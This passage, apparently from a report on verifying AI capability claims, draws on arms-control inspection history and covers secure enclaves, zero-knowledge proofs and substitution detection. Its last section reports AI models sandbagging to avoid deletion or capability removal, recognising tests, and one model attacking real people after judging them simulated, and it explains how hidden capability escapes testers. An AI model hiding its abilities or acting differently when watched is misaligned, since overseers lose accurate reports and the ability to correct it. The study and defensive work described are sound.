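Combining two independent methods of estimating an explosion's yield, each uncertain by a factor of 2, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Combining methods does not remove the bias caused by the rock at the Soviet site, which only explosions of known yield there could correct.

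The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yield of Soviet nuclear tests on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurement and worried that foreign technicians so close to a bomb would learn about its design.

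In May 1988 the two governments signed a 105-page agreement to try both methods at both test sites. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* describes the preparations. In June each side gave the other the yields and geological data of five past explosions, along with rock cores from its test site, so that both could calibrate their seismic formulas. Forty-five Soviet personnel worked in Nevada, where fences and armed guards kept the two teams apart. Soviet inspectors in Kazakhstan found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in the Americans' luggage, and three Americans were barred from returning. The explosions took place in Nevada on August 17 and in Kazakhstan on September 14.

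The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. Press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine put the CORRTEX readings at about 155 and 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. US officials insisted that the test was clearly below the limit. They may well have been right, since CORRTEX was supposed to be accurate only to within about 30%, but they had not given the Soviet Union the same benefit of the doubt.

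The experiment showed that each side could measure a nuclear explosion at the other's most secret site under agreed rules, but one explosion was not enough to show which method was generally better. The public learned much less because the US government refused to release the yields of the Soviet joint test and the five earlier Soviet tests, although Soviet officials reportedly had no objection.

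The Senate approved the treaty, with new verification rules, on September 25, 1990, and it was ratified on December 11. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) attributes this to the experiment's success. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* emphasizes the trust built between the two countries' weapons scientists more.

Van der Vink and Paine think the technical dispute was largely a distraction. They believe that seismic methods, once calibrated, would have been about as accurate as CORRTEX, and that American officials who opposed a complete test ban used the dispute to delay one. CORRTEX needs a hole drilled in advance, so it cannot detect a secret test. Paine worked for an environmental group that ran its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan, so he was hardly neutral. But a former Pentagon official had made a similar point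 in 1988, writing that opponents of further limits saw CORRTEX's drawbacks as advantages.

### The chemical-weapons laboratories

When inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) bring back a sample from a suspected attack, the accused government has a strong motive to call the analysis biased or incompetent. The OPCW therefore uses laboratories in many countries and requires them to prove their competence repeatedly.

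OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Iran, India and Pakistan. Each must hold outside accreditation and normally take at least one proficiency test a year. Its last three test scores must be three A's, or two A's and a B. If a laboratory falls short, the OPCW stops sending it real samples and can suspend it or withdraw its designation.

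Four laboratories were under suspension in March 2026. The published grades suggest that they were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, since only these had a C or D in their last three tests. Both Russian laboratories had straight A's. An American official who distrusts the Russian government can still see that its chemists passed the same tests as American chemists, and that friendly countries' laboratories did not always pass.

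The tests are hard to pass by guessing. A laboratory receives six samples and has 15 days to analyse them and report, according to slides published by Turkey's disaster agency, AFAD. One or two of the chemicals are often missing from the standard databases. A laboratory that reports a chemical that was not there fails the whole test, so it cannot protect itself by listing everything it suspects. An AI tester who reported cheating or a dangerous ability in every model would never miss a real case, but should also fail because of the false reports.

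Rivals also grade each other's laboratories. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes a round of tests in which a Chinese military laboratory evaluated the reports of 22 laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Nineteen of the 22 got an A. Livermore has served as the evaluator in other rounds.

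In a real investigation, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site. The inspected country may keep a portion of each sample for its own analysis. Each laboratory receives three unlabelled containers holding the real sample, a blank and a control. Livermore's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* notes that the blank was labelled in the proficiency tests of the time. Livermore ran the exercise to practise under more realistic conditions.

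These precautions did not persuade Russia in 2018. That March, someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok nerve agent and blamed Russia. The OPCW collected its own samples at Britain's request, and its designated laboratories confirmed the identification.

Russia rejected the findings. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that a Swiss laboratory had also found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent that he associated with NATO countries. The OPCW replied that its own staff had put a chemical used to make BZ into a control sample, unrelated to Salisbury, to test whether the laboratory could detect it. The control worked, but someone who wanted to discredit the findings could still use it to confuse the public.

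Chemists could identify the poison but not who had used it, which mattered more to Russia and Britain. The OPCW does not disclose which laboratories work on which case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*, so outsiders also have to take some of the procedure on trust. Laboratories can analyse only what inspectors bring them. The convention allows a member to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reported that no country had ever done so.

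### The atomic energy agency's samples

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what countries declare about their nuclear material. For decades its inspectors concentrated on declared sites. Baker recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that the inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared facilities and that Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments then agreed to much stronger checks.

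One of these checks looks for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. Work with either material leaves particles too small to see, which settle on surfaces and are very hard to remove completely. Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample* describes how an inspector takes a sealed kit to the site and wipes a surface with a cloth. The IAEA replaces the site's name with a code and screens the cloth at its clean laboratory in Austria. It then sends cloths from the same place to laboratories in other countries, which measure the mix of isotopes in the particles. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, so a particle with 60% must have come from an enrichment plant.

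The IAEA mixes the real samples with blank cloths and cloths carrying known material, all disguised so that the analysts cannot tell them apart. If a laboratory finds enriched uranium on a blank, it has contaminated the cloth or misread its instruments. By early 1997, the network had certified laboratories in four countries, and their representatives met every year to review their performance.

This kind of analysis can expose an understated capability. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times, so it probably had more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors could tell from the samples that the declaration was false, but not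 how much plutonium it left out.

Enriched uranium particles found in a country may also have been produced elsewhere. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, and Iran said they had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. In 2005, after examining parts from Pakistan, the IAEA concluded that the evidence mostly supported this explanation. The laboratories had measured the particles correctly from the start, but the IAEA needed access to another country's equipment to check Iran's account of where they came from.

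### What AI testers could copy

| Feature | Nuclear test experiment | Chemical samples | Nuclear samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal access | Each side measured at the other's site | Every member must accept inspection | Limited, since nuclear-weapon states are mostly exempt |
| Shared calibration | Exchange of past yields and rock cores | Regular proficiency tests | Reference materials and comparisons between laboratories |
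| Samples of hidden origin | None | Unlabelled sample, blank and control | Coded cloths with hidden controls |
| More than one laboratory | Both sides measured both explosions | At least two | Several in the network |

The exchange of yield data from past nuclear tests is probably the easiest part to adapt to AI. American and Chinese testers could swap old models and full records of how each side had tested them, then check whether their own methods gave similar scores. If one side's harness consistently scored certain models too high, as the Nevada formula overestimated the yields of Soviet tests, the comparison would reveal the error before anyone used the harness in a dispute.

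Hidden controls would also be useful. An organiser could give a laboratory the same open-weight model twice under different names, presented once as American and once as Chinese, and check whether the scores differed by more than chance. Disguising a model's origin is harder than hiding the origin of a cloth, because a model's answers may reveal its developer. The organiser could also include an older model whose score is already well known.

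Chemical and nuclear inspectors have to divide a small amount of material among their laboratories, and the analysis may use it up. Model weights can be copied exactly, so any number of laboratories could test the same model and repeat the test years later. But a developer will be far less willing to give many laboratories its most valuable model than a government is to give them a small sample of material.

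### Whether the comparison holds for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI. Hatz finds that verification is a dominant theme, and that most authors stress how hard it is to monitor software that changes quickly and has both civilian and military uses. She still considers the comparison worthwhile, partly because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

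Baker makes the main optimistic case. He reports that the strongest verification system in each of three kinds of nuclear treaty had no known major failure, although there had been only a few known attempts at serious cheating. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors had managed. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly think that rules for computing in data centres could be verifiable within a few years, given a serious effort. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws on nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and concludes that AI agreements will need robust ways to detect cheating.

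These hopes rest mostly on checking computer chips, which inspectors can count. From the count, they may learn that a country could have trained a larger model than it admits to, but not how well any model performs. Baker's argument is therefore more useful against a secret training run than against an inflated benchmark score.

Sceptics make three objections that bear on capability claims. The first is that nothing physical reveals what a model can do. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but in a data centre they would find no physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computing, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms inspectors rely on measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Researchers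 who study the inner workings of AI models do not yet have a method that produces evidence all experts accept.

The second difficulty is copying. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* contrasts models, which people can copy indefinitely, with nuclear technology, which depends on scarce raw materials. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable", partly because of copying. That is too sweeping for claims of high ability, which a demonstration can settle, but much closer to the truth when a developer or government claims to have no stronger model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more hopeful about learning from existing inspectorates, but it also accepts that the physical limits on nuclear material don't apply to model weights.

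Capability also depends on elicitation, so a model's score varies with the harness and the token budget, whereas the Nevada bomb had one yield, even if the instruments disagreed about it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that limits on training have a related problem, because a model can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer when it answers, with no new training run for inspectors to detect.

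Daley accepts the comparison as "methodological, not strategic". Nuclear rivals sometimes accepted limits because each could destroy the other, whereas an AI leader that expects a lasting advantage may see no reason to accept inspection. He also warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Records that prove how a company used its chips may also reveal its research schedule, so the company restricts them. The other side then becomes less certain and demands more access, which increases the company's fear of spying.

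The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, rejects the comparison more firmly. It says that trying to count and cap AI like a class of weapons is a "category error", because countries are competing over a general-purpose technology and the industry behind it. This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits AI, but two countries could agree on how to test each other's models without limiting AI.

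The political will to verify treaties may be scarcer than the technical means. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. How much doubt to accept is also a political choice. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Daley notes that no seismologist had worked out either figure. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

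Before governments agreed on a test-ban treaty, the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the treaty's negotiators built its verification system on that work. Daley suggests that AI laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists also start joint trials before there is a political agreement, but in much shorter cycles, because a test designed over 20 years would be useless for AI.

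## Proving a test result without handing over the model

A nuclear inspector can take a sample from a uranium plant without taking the plant away, but an AI test puts one side's secrets at risk. Either the developer hands over the model's weights (its trained parameters), which can then be copied, or the tester sends its secret questions to the developer's servers, which ARC Prize declined to do with Claude Fable 5. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls the problem of protecting both sides "mutual privacy".

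Testers have mostly relied on contracts in which the developer promises not to keep the questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an honest developer could accidentally include the questions in later training data. Hashes, protected hardware and zero-knowledge proofs reduce the need for such promises.

### Fixing the model and the questions in advance

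A hash is a short code computed from a file, the kind of fingerprint used in the sample registration. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash of its weights and a tester publishes the hash of its questions, anyone who can hash a file they use later can detect a swap.

Short secrets need extra protection. If a tester hashes only a pass mark between 0 and 200, the developer can hash all 201 possibilities to find the match. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this. A tester can also hash each of 200 tasks separately, then combine the codes in pairs until only one is left. The tester can later show inspectors 40 of the tasks and prove, with at most eight extra codes for each, that they belong to the original set, while keeping the other 160 secret.

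Hashing takes very little compute and requires no trust in the other side, although a third party should record the date. But a hash alone does not show which model produced a score. A tester who receives only answers over the internet cannot compute the hash of the model that produced them. A compressed copy of a model has a different hash from the original, so the developer needs to hash the version it serves.

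### Running a secret test on a secret model

Some processors can run programs in a secure enclave, a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts. The machine's owner can switch the enclave off but should not be able to read or change what is inside. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that identify genuine chips. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash, producing a signed statement called an attestation.

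Before sending any secrets, each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. It also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in the attestation, so nobody can reuse an old one. Trask and colleagues stress that both sides should be able to rebuild the software from its source code and get the same hash. Otherwise they know that a fixed program is running, but not what it does.

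*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a small version of the whole procedure, which the researchers built on Amazon's cloud. The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the test and signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). They attribute the gap to the compression and a smaller context size, not to the enclave.

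The prototype was slow because Amazon's enclaves had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, but that matches its figures for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Newer GPUs have their own protected mode, which slows them by less than 5%, according to Trask and colleagues.

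OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for joint work on private data, has taken part in two trials with GPUs. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the first, held in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic. It used the public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side put a real secret at risk. The process took 28 minutes, of which transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on and approving the code.

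The second trial used material that was actually confidential. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (August 2026) that outsiders had tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without either side seeing the other's material. The model ran on a single GPU. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased prompts from a safety benchmark by MLCommons, and Singapore AISI used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

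Each side also had code it wanted to hide. OpenMined's software lets a party redact parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave. But Google's code relied on proprietary components that were too hard to replace for the trial, so AVERI agreed to run some code it could not inspect. The parties also could not independently rebuild all the system software, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

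Trask and colleagues disclose all of these gaps, which matter a great deal to a rival. An enclave protects its users from a dishonest cloud company as long as that company does not collude with the chip maker. In this trial, the cloud company was also the model's developer, which had the most to gain from seeing the prompts. A competitor would want a different company to host the test. The technical report contains no scores, so the trial provides evidence that the procedure can work but none about Gemini's capabilities. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

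### Mathematical proofs of a model's answers

A zero-knowledge proof works without a trusted chip. The developer writes the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and produces a file showing that they hold for weights with the published hash. Anyone can check this file on an ordinary computer without learning the weights. If the developer had altered a step, some equations would fail, and the checks are designed to detect this with near certainty.

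*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied such proofs to whole evaluations. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the proofs for the full test took up less than 100 megabytes. A developer could prove only the overall accuracy and keep the individual answers private. The paper also included a small imitation of GPT-2, but that model needed a separate proof for every token.

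Researchers have since applied the technique to far larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a time for zkLLM, a 2024 system. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presented a competing system and compared it with FlashProve.

| System | Model | Reported proving speed | Hides the weights |
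|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token | 111 tokens a second on one GPU | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 44 tokens a second on one GPU | No |

Proving is still much slower than running the model. Solberg reports that it takes 41 to 50 times as long for Sable, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites 71 to 93 times for FlashProve. The speeds in the table also measure different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers 1,024 tokens but checks only the token that follows them, so each checked token takes about nine seconds. At that rate, a developer could prove the results of a 200-question test with one-letter answers in about half an hour, if the model answered without reasoning first.

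Sable checks every token of a reply and whether the reply ended where it should. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, though, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them, so Solberg recommends Sable for open-weight models. Proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. The sample registration allowed 2 million tokens for each of 200 programs, so if the cost grew in proportion, a full proof would cost about $6,250 and occupy one GPU for 105 days. A large developer could afford that, but the longest sequence Solberg proved was 16,384 tokens. The proof also covers only what the model wrote, not the commands the harness ran or the checks it applied.

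Both systems prove the outputs of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary decimal arithmetic can vary slightly between runs. This version's preferred next token differed from the original model's in 6.8% to 9.4% of positions for FlashProve and 13.7% for Sable's Qwen2.5, although two newer Qwen models stayed within 1.6 points of their original MMLU scores. A proved success shows that the whole-number version can do the task, but a proved failure is less informative because the rounding may have weakened the model.

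These proofs keep the weights secret but not the questions, because the developer has to run the model on the questions. The tester can wait to reveal the questions until the developer has published the hash of its weights, so that the developer can't train on them for that test. But the tester then needs new questions for the next test.

Song proposes a cheaper method that works with the decimal arithmetic companies actually use and proves only random samples of the calculation. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the work is false, $k$ random checks all miss it with probability

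$$(1 - \sigma)^k$$

With Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering this limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving about 6.6 times as much work. The proof needs this many samples because a provider could privately discard failed proofs and try again. Song's full demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

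Some claims about proof systems are hard to check. In August 2026, the start-up Attestable reported a speed of 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that outsiders could neither rerun the benchmark nor assess the proof system's security, because Attestable had not named the system. Solberg, by contrast, published Sable's code and the scripts behind every measurement.

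### Checking which model customers receive

A developer could pass a test with one model and serve customers a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers several ways to hide this, such as sending only some requests to the substitute or using the real model whenever a request looks like a benchmark question.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect substitution from the text alone. This is hard because honest providers run the same model with different settings, so their answers also vary. The researchers collected 143,955 responses from services that offered two open-weight models and from substitutes. Their method wrongly flagged any of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider sent 10% of requests to a substitute, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions.

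Those rates are good enough to justify a closer look but not a public accusation. Suppose one service in 20 cheats. At a detection rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, only about a third of the services that fail the test are cheating. Among services that also fail a second, independent test, the share rises to 84%, but a service with unusual settings may well fail both for the same innocent reason. The method is also harder to apply to a closed model, because an outsider has no trusted copy to compare it with.

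Cryptography can provide stronger evidence if the provider cooperates. In the last step of Schnabl and colleagues' procedure, an enclave serves a model only if its hash matches that of the tested model, and attaches an attestation to every answer. South and colleagues suggest that customers challenge the provider to prove which model produced particular answers. If a provider uses a substitute model for 10% of its answers, 44 random challenges have a 99% chance of including at least one of those answers. This takes far fewer checks than Song's method because the provider has already sent its answers and cannot retry in private.

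### One exchange between two rivals

Suppose developer X claims that its model repairs more than 60% of faulty programs, and competitor Y doubts it. X keeps its weights secret, and Y has written 240 test programs that it wants to reuse. They could test the claim as follows.

| Step | What happens | How someone could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Terms | X and Y register the harness, budget, scoring code and pass mark of 132 out of 200 | Y insists on a harness that handicaps X's model |
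| 2. Commitment | X publishes the hash of its weights, and Y publishes the hash of its programs | X commits to a version trained specially for this kind of test |
| 3. Inspection | A third party reads 40 random programs, which then drop out of the test | Y hides a few impossible programs among the other 200 |
| 4. Machine | A neutral company hosts an enclave, and X and Y compare its attestation with software they have rebuilt themselves | The host breaks the chip's protection |
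| 5. Loading | X and Y send encrypted files, and the enclave stops if a hash does not match | Code that one side has hidden leaks the other side's data |
| 6. Test | The enclave runs all 200 programs and applies the scoring code | The host switches off a run that one side expects to lose |
| 7. Publication | The enclave signs the score together with the hashes | X serves its customers a different model |

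Some of these gaps are easy to narrow. If the enclave signs a record when the test begins, everyone can see if a run started but never finished. If no model has solved a program, Y can reveal the program and Y's own repair of it to show that the task was possible.

Checking how the model got its score is harder. If the enclave releases only the score, both sides keep their secrets, but nobody can check whether the model cheated. Such a check can change the result, as it did when reviewers read GPT-5.4's successes and its time horizon fell from 13 hours to 6. If Y reads the full record, it may learn how X's model works, and if X reads it, X learns Y's programs. The two could send the record to a reviewer they both accept. In the Google trial, AVERI's staff received and graded the model's answers, but AVERI was not Google's competitor.

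### Foreign chips and neutral data centres

The enclave's guarantees depend on secrets stored inside the chip. If those leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify chips, someone could forge an attestation. Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks on protected hardware. According to noze, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 protection is meant to withstand. A government that hosts the test in its own data centre could try such an attack, which a company renting a machine in someone else's would find hard to carry out.

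The chips in these trials came from American companies. To rely on them, a Chinese laboratory would have to trust Intel, AMD or NVIDIA not to help the US government, and an American laboratory would have the same worry about Chinese chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several kinds of hardware so that each side can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a score harder to fake but puts the secrets at greater risk, because the weights and questions must be loaded onto every machine. If two kinds of chip each have an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are, which would let someone forge matching scores, is 0.25%. The chance that at least one is, which could expose the secrets, is almost 10%.

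A state fears that the openness needed to prove its compliance will make it less secure, a general problem that Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. One of their solutions is a data centre that can run computations without revealing the inputs, using hardware and code that both sides have verified. They would combine it with simple monitoring devices in each country's own data centres. They estimate that such verification is a few years away, but they assume difficult conditions, including military use of AI and training spread across many small sites, so a joint test of one model should be easier to arrange.

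Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the dispute over chips, since each country can check them on its own computers. A mistake in the software could still let a false proof through. Anthropic has a machine-checked proof that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but according to Solberg it has only tested, not proved correct, the programs that carry out the protocol. A suspicious government could write its own checking program.

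A rival can't use any of these techniques to determine whether the test was a good one. An enclave could have signed a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours if the scoring code counted cheating as failure, or 270 hours if it didn't, and both attestations would have been valid. A developer can also commit to a model that deliberately underperforms, or keep a stronger one out of the exchange.

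## Whether testers can find capability that is being hidden

In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University used onboard equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned the work. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, kept within the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

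After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. In September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its next diesel models, it admitted that its software recognised the official test. The software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and ran the full emission controls only during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency said emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the limit.

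The laboratory's instruments had worked correctly, and a second laboratory running the same test would have got the same result. The engineers exposed the problem by measuring the cars in conditions the software did not recognise as a test. A developer's claim that its model cannot do something dangerous has a similar weakness, because a low score may mean only that the ability did not appear during the test.

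### Weak setups, weakened versions and models that hold back

The most common reason for a misleadingly low score is probably that the tester used a poor harness or too small a budget, not that anyone hid capability. OpenAI calls this a measurement failure if the tester could have avoided it.

A developer may also submit a weakened version, such as an early snapshot, a heavily compressed copy or a model trained to do badly on certain tasks. Volkswagen's case was similar in that its own engineers wrote the software. Proving which model took the test does not prevent this, because the developer can name the weakened one. A developer can also hide a capability by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that training meant to remove a dangerous ability may only suppress it. The developer would then sincerely report that the ability was gone.

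Finally, a model may underperform without being trained or told to. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test with a note stating that high-scoring models would face deletion. It worked out the right answers but submitted answers that earned a failing score, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 also sandbagged in some tests to avoid losing capabilities, though it was deceptive less often than o3.

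UK AISI's December 2025 report on AI trends was more reassuring. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) says the report found that models could underperform when prompted to, but found no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. The o3 result is compatible with this finding, because the experimenters had given the model a reason to fail, though they did not tell it to act on that reason. The experiment does not show how often a model would hold back in an ordinary test that gave it no such reason.

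### A contest between hiders and testers

Taylor and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, staged a contest to find out how well testers can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two scored at least ten percentage points below their real ability on one or more benchmarks. A secret trigger restored their full performance, which proved that the ability was still there. The other three models did not sandbag.

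A second team received the models and their benchmark scores and had to work out which models were sandbagging. In the first round, the team had 160 hours of staff time to read the models' answers, try different instructions and examine their internal signals. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models on a few worked examples. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was sandbagging.

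| Model | Truth | First round | Second round, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

If more than 50% confidence that a model was sandbagging counts as an accusation, the testers judged one of the five models correctly in the first round and two in the second. They caught one of the two sandbagging models in each round, a different one each time. They also accused all three honest models in the first round and two of them in the second. After the first round, they wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Catching Oak was partly luck, because they were more confident that it was sandbagging on a reasoning test, where it was not, than on the cybersecurity tasks, where it was.

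At the second round's rates, a model that testers accused of sandbagging would be less likely to be doing it than a model they cleared. Suppose 10 of every 100 models sandbag. Testers would accuse 5 of those 10 and 60 of the 90 honest models, so only 8% of the accused models would be sandbagging, compared with 14% of the cleared ones. These rates are very uncertain, though. The testers caught one sandbagging model out of two, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 1% to 99%, and Taylor and colleagues state that they had too few models to estimate the rate.

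Further training was the testers' most effective method. Training on a single correct example from the relevant benchmark restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The testers ran out of time to try this on Oak's cybersecurity tasks, or on Yew at all. Later analysis suggests that it would probably have exposed Oak and made the testers less suspicious of Yew. But training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so an improvement does not prove that a model was holding back.

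Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training mainly to remove possible sandbagging. A regulator checking whether a model crosses a danger threshold can use the score after training to measure its ability, without knowing why the earlier score was lower. Training is much less useful to a competitor who wants to prove that a developer cheated. The tester also has to guess correctly which ability is being hidden, because training on other benchmarks did not restore the hidden performance.

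The contest represents a dishonest developer reasonably well, because the first team directly trained its models to underperform. It is a poorer guide to models that underperform without such training, which might reveal this in their written reasoning or resist attempts to restore their performance. All the benchmarks also had clear right answers, and sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended work.

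UK AISI's May 2026 follow-up, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews and did not repeat the contest. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on UK AISI's tests of unreleased models. Many of the properties that let people monitor a model were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

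### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead the developer to remove some of the model's abilities or block its release. The model answered 99.6% correctly on a set of tasks where it had an incentive to score below 50%, and it scored 100% on two other sets. According to OpenAI, this was the first of its models that did not sandbag on any of these tasks. But the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the samples with the incentive to score below 50%, compared with 0% without it. In some samples, the reasoning explicitly mentioned a test of sandbagging or deception.

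Both conditions were tests, so the model was apparently reacting to the incentive and not to testing in general. The high scores are harder to interpret, because an honest model would get them, but so would one that had worked out that Apollo was looking for sandbagging.

Evaluation awareness was more widespread in the tests behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with Apollo's 52%, because the models, tests and definitions differ.

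Chinese models show the same tendency. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes tests by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Within a few months, Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen from almost nothing to near the level of American models, so neither country can treat this as a problem only with the other's models.

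A model that knows it is being tested will not necessarily underperform. Most students try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. To deceive a tester as Volkswagen's software did, a model must also recognise when it is *not* being tested, which none of these percentages measures. Suppose a model solves 70% of tasks normally but only 20% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, it will score about 22%. If it also suspects a test in 90% of real use, customers will see only 25%, so it fools the tester but rarely uses its ability. If it suspects a test in just 5% of real use, customers will see about 68%.

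A model can also be wrong about being in a test. During a UK AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated repeats of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The paper advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

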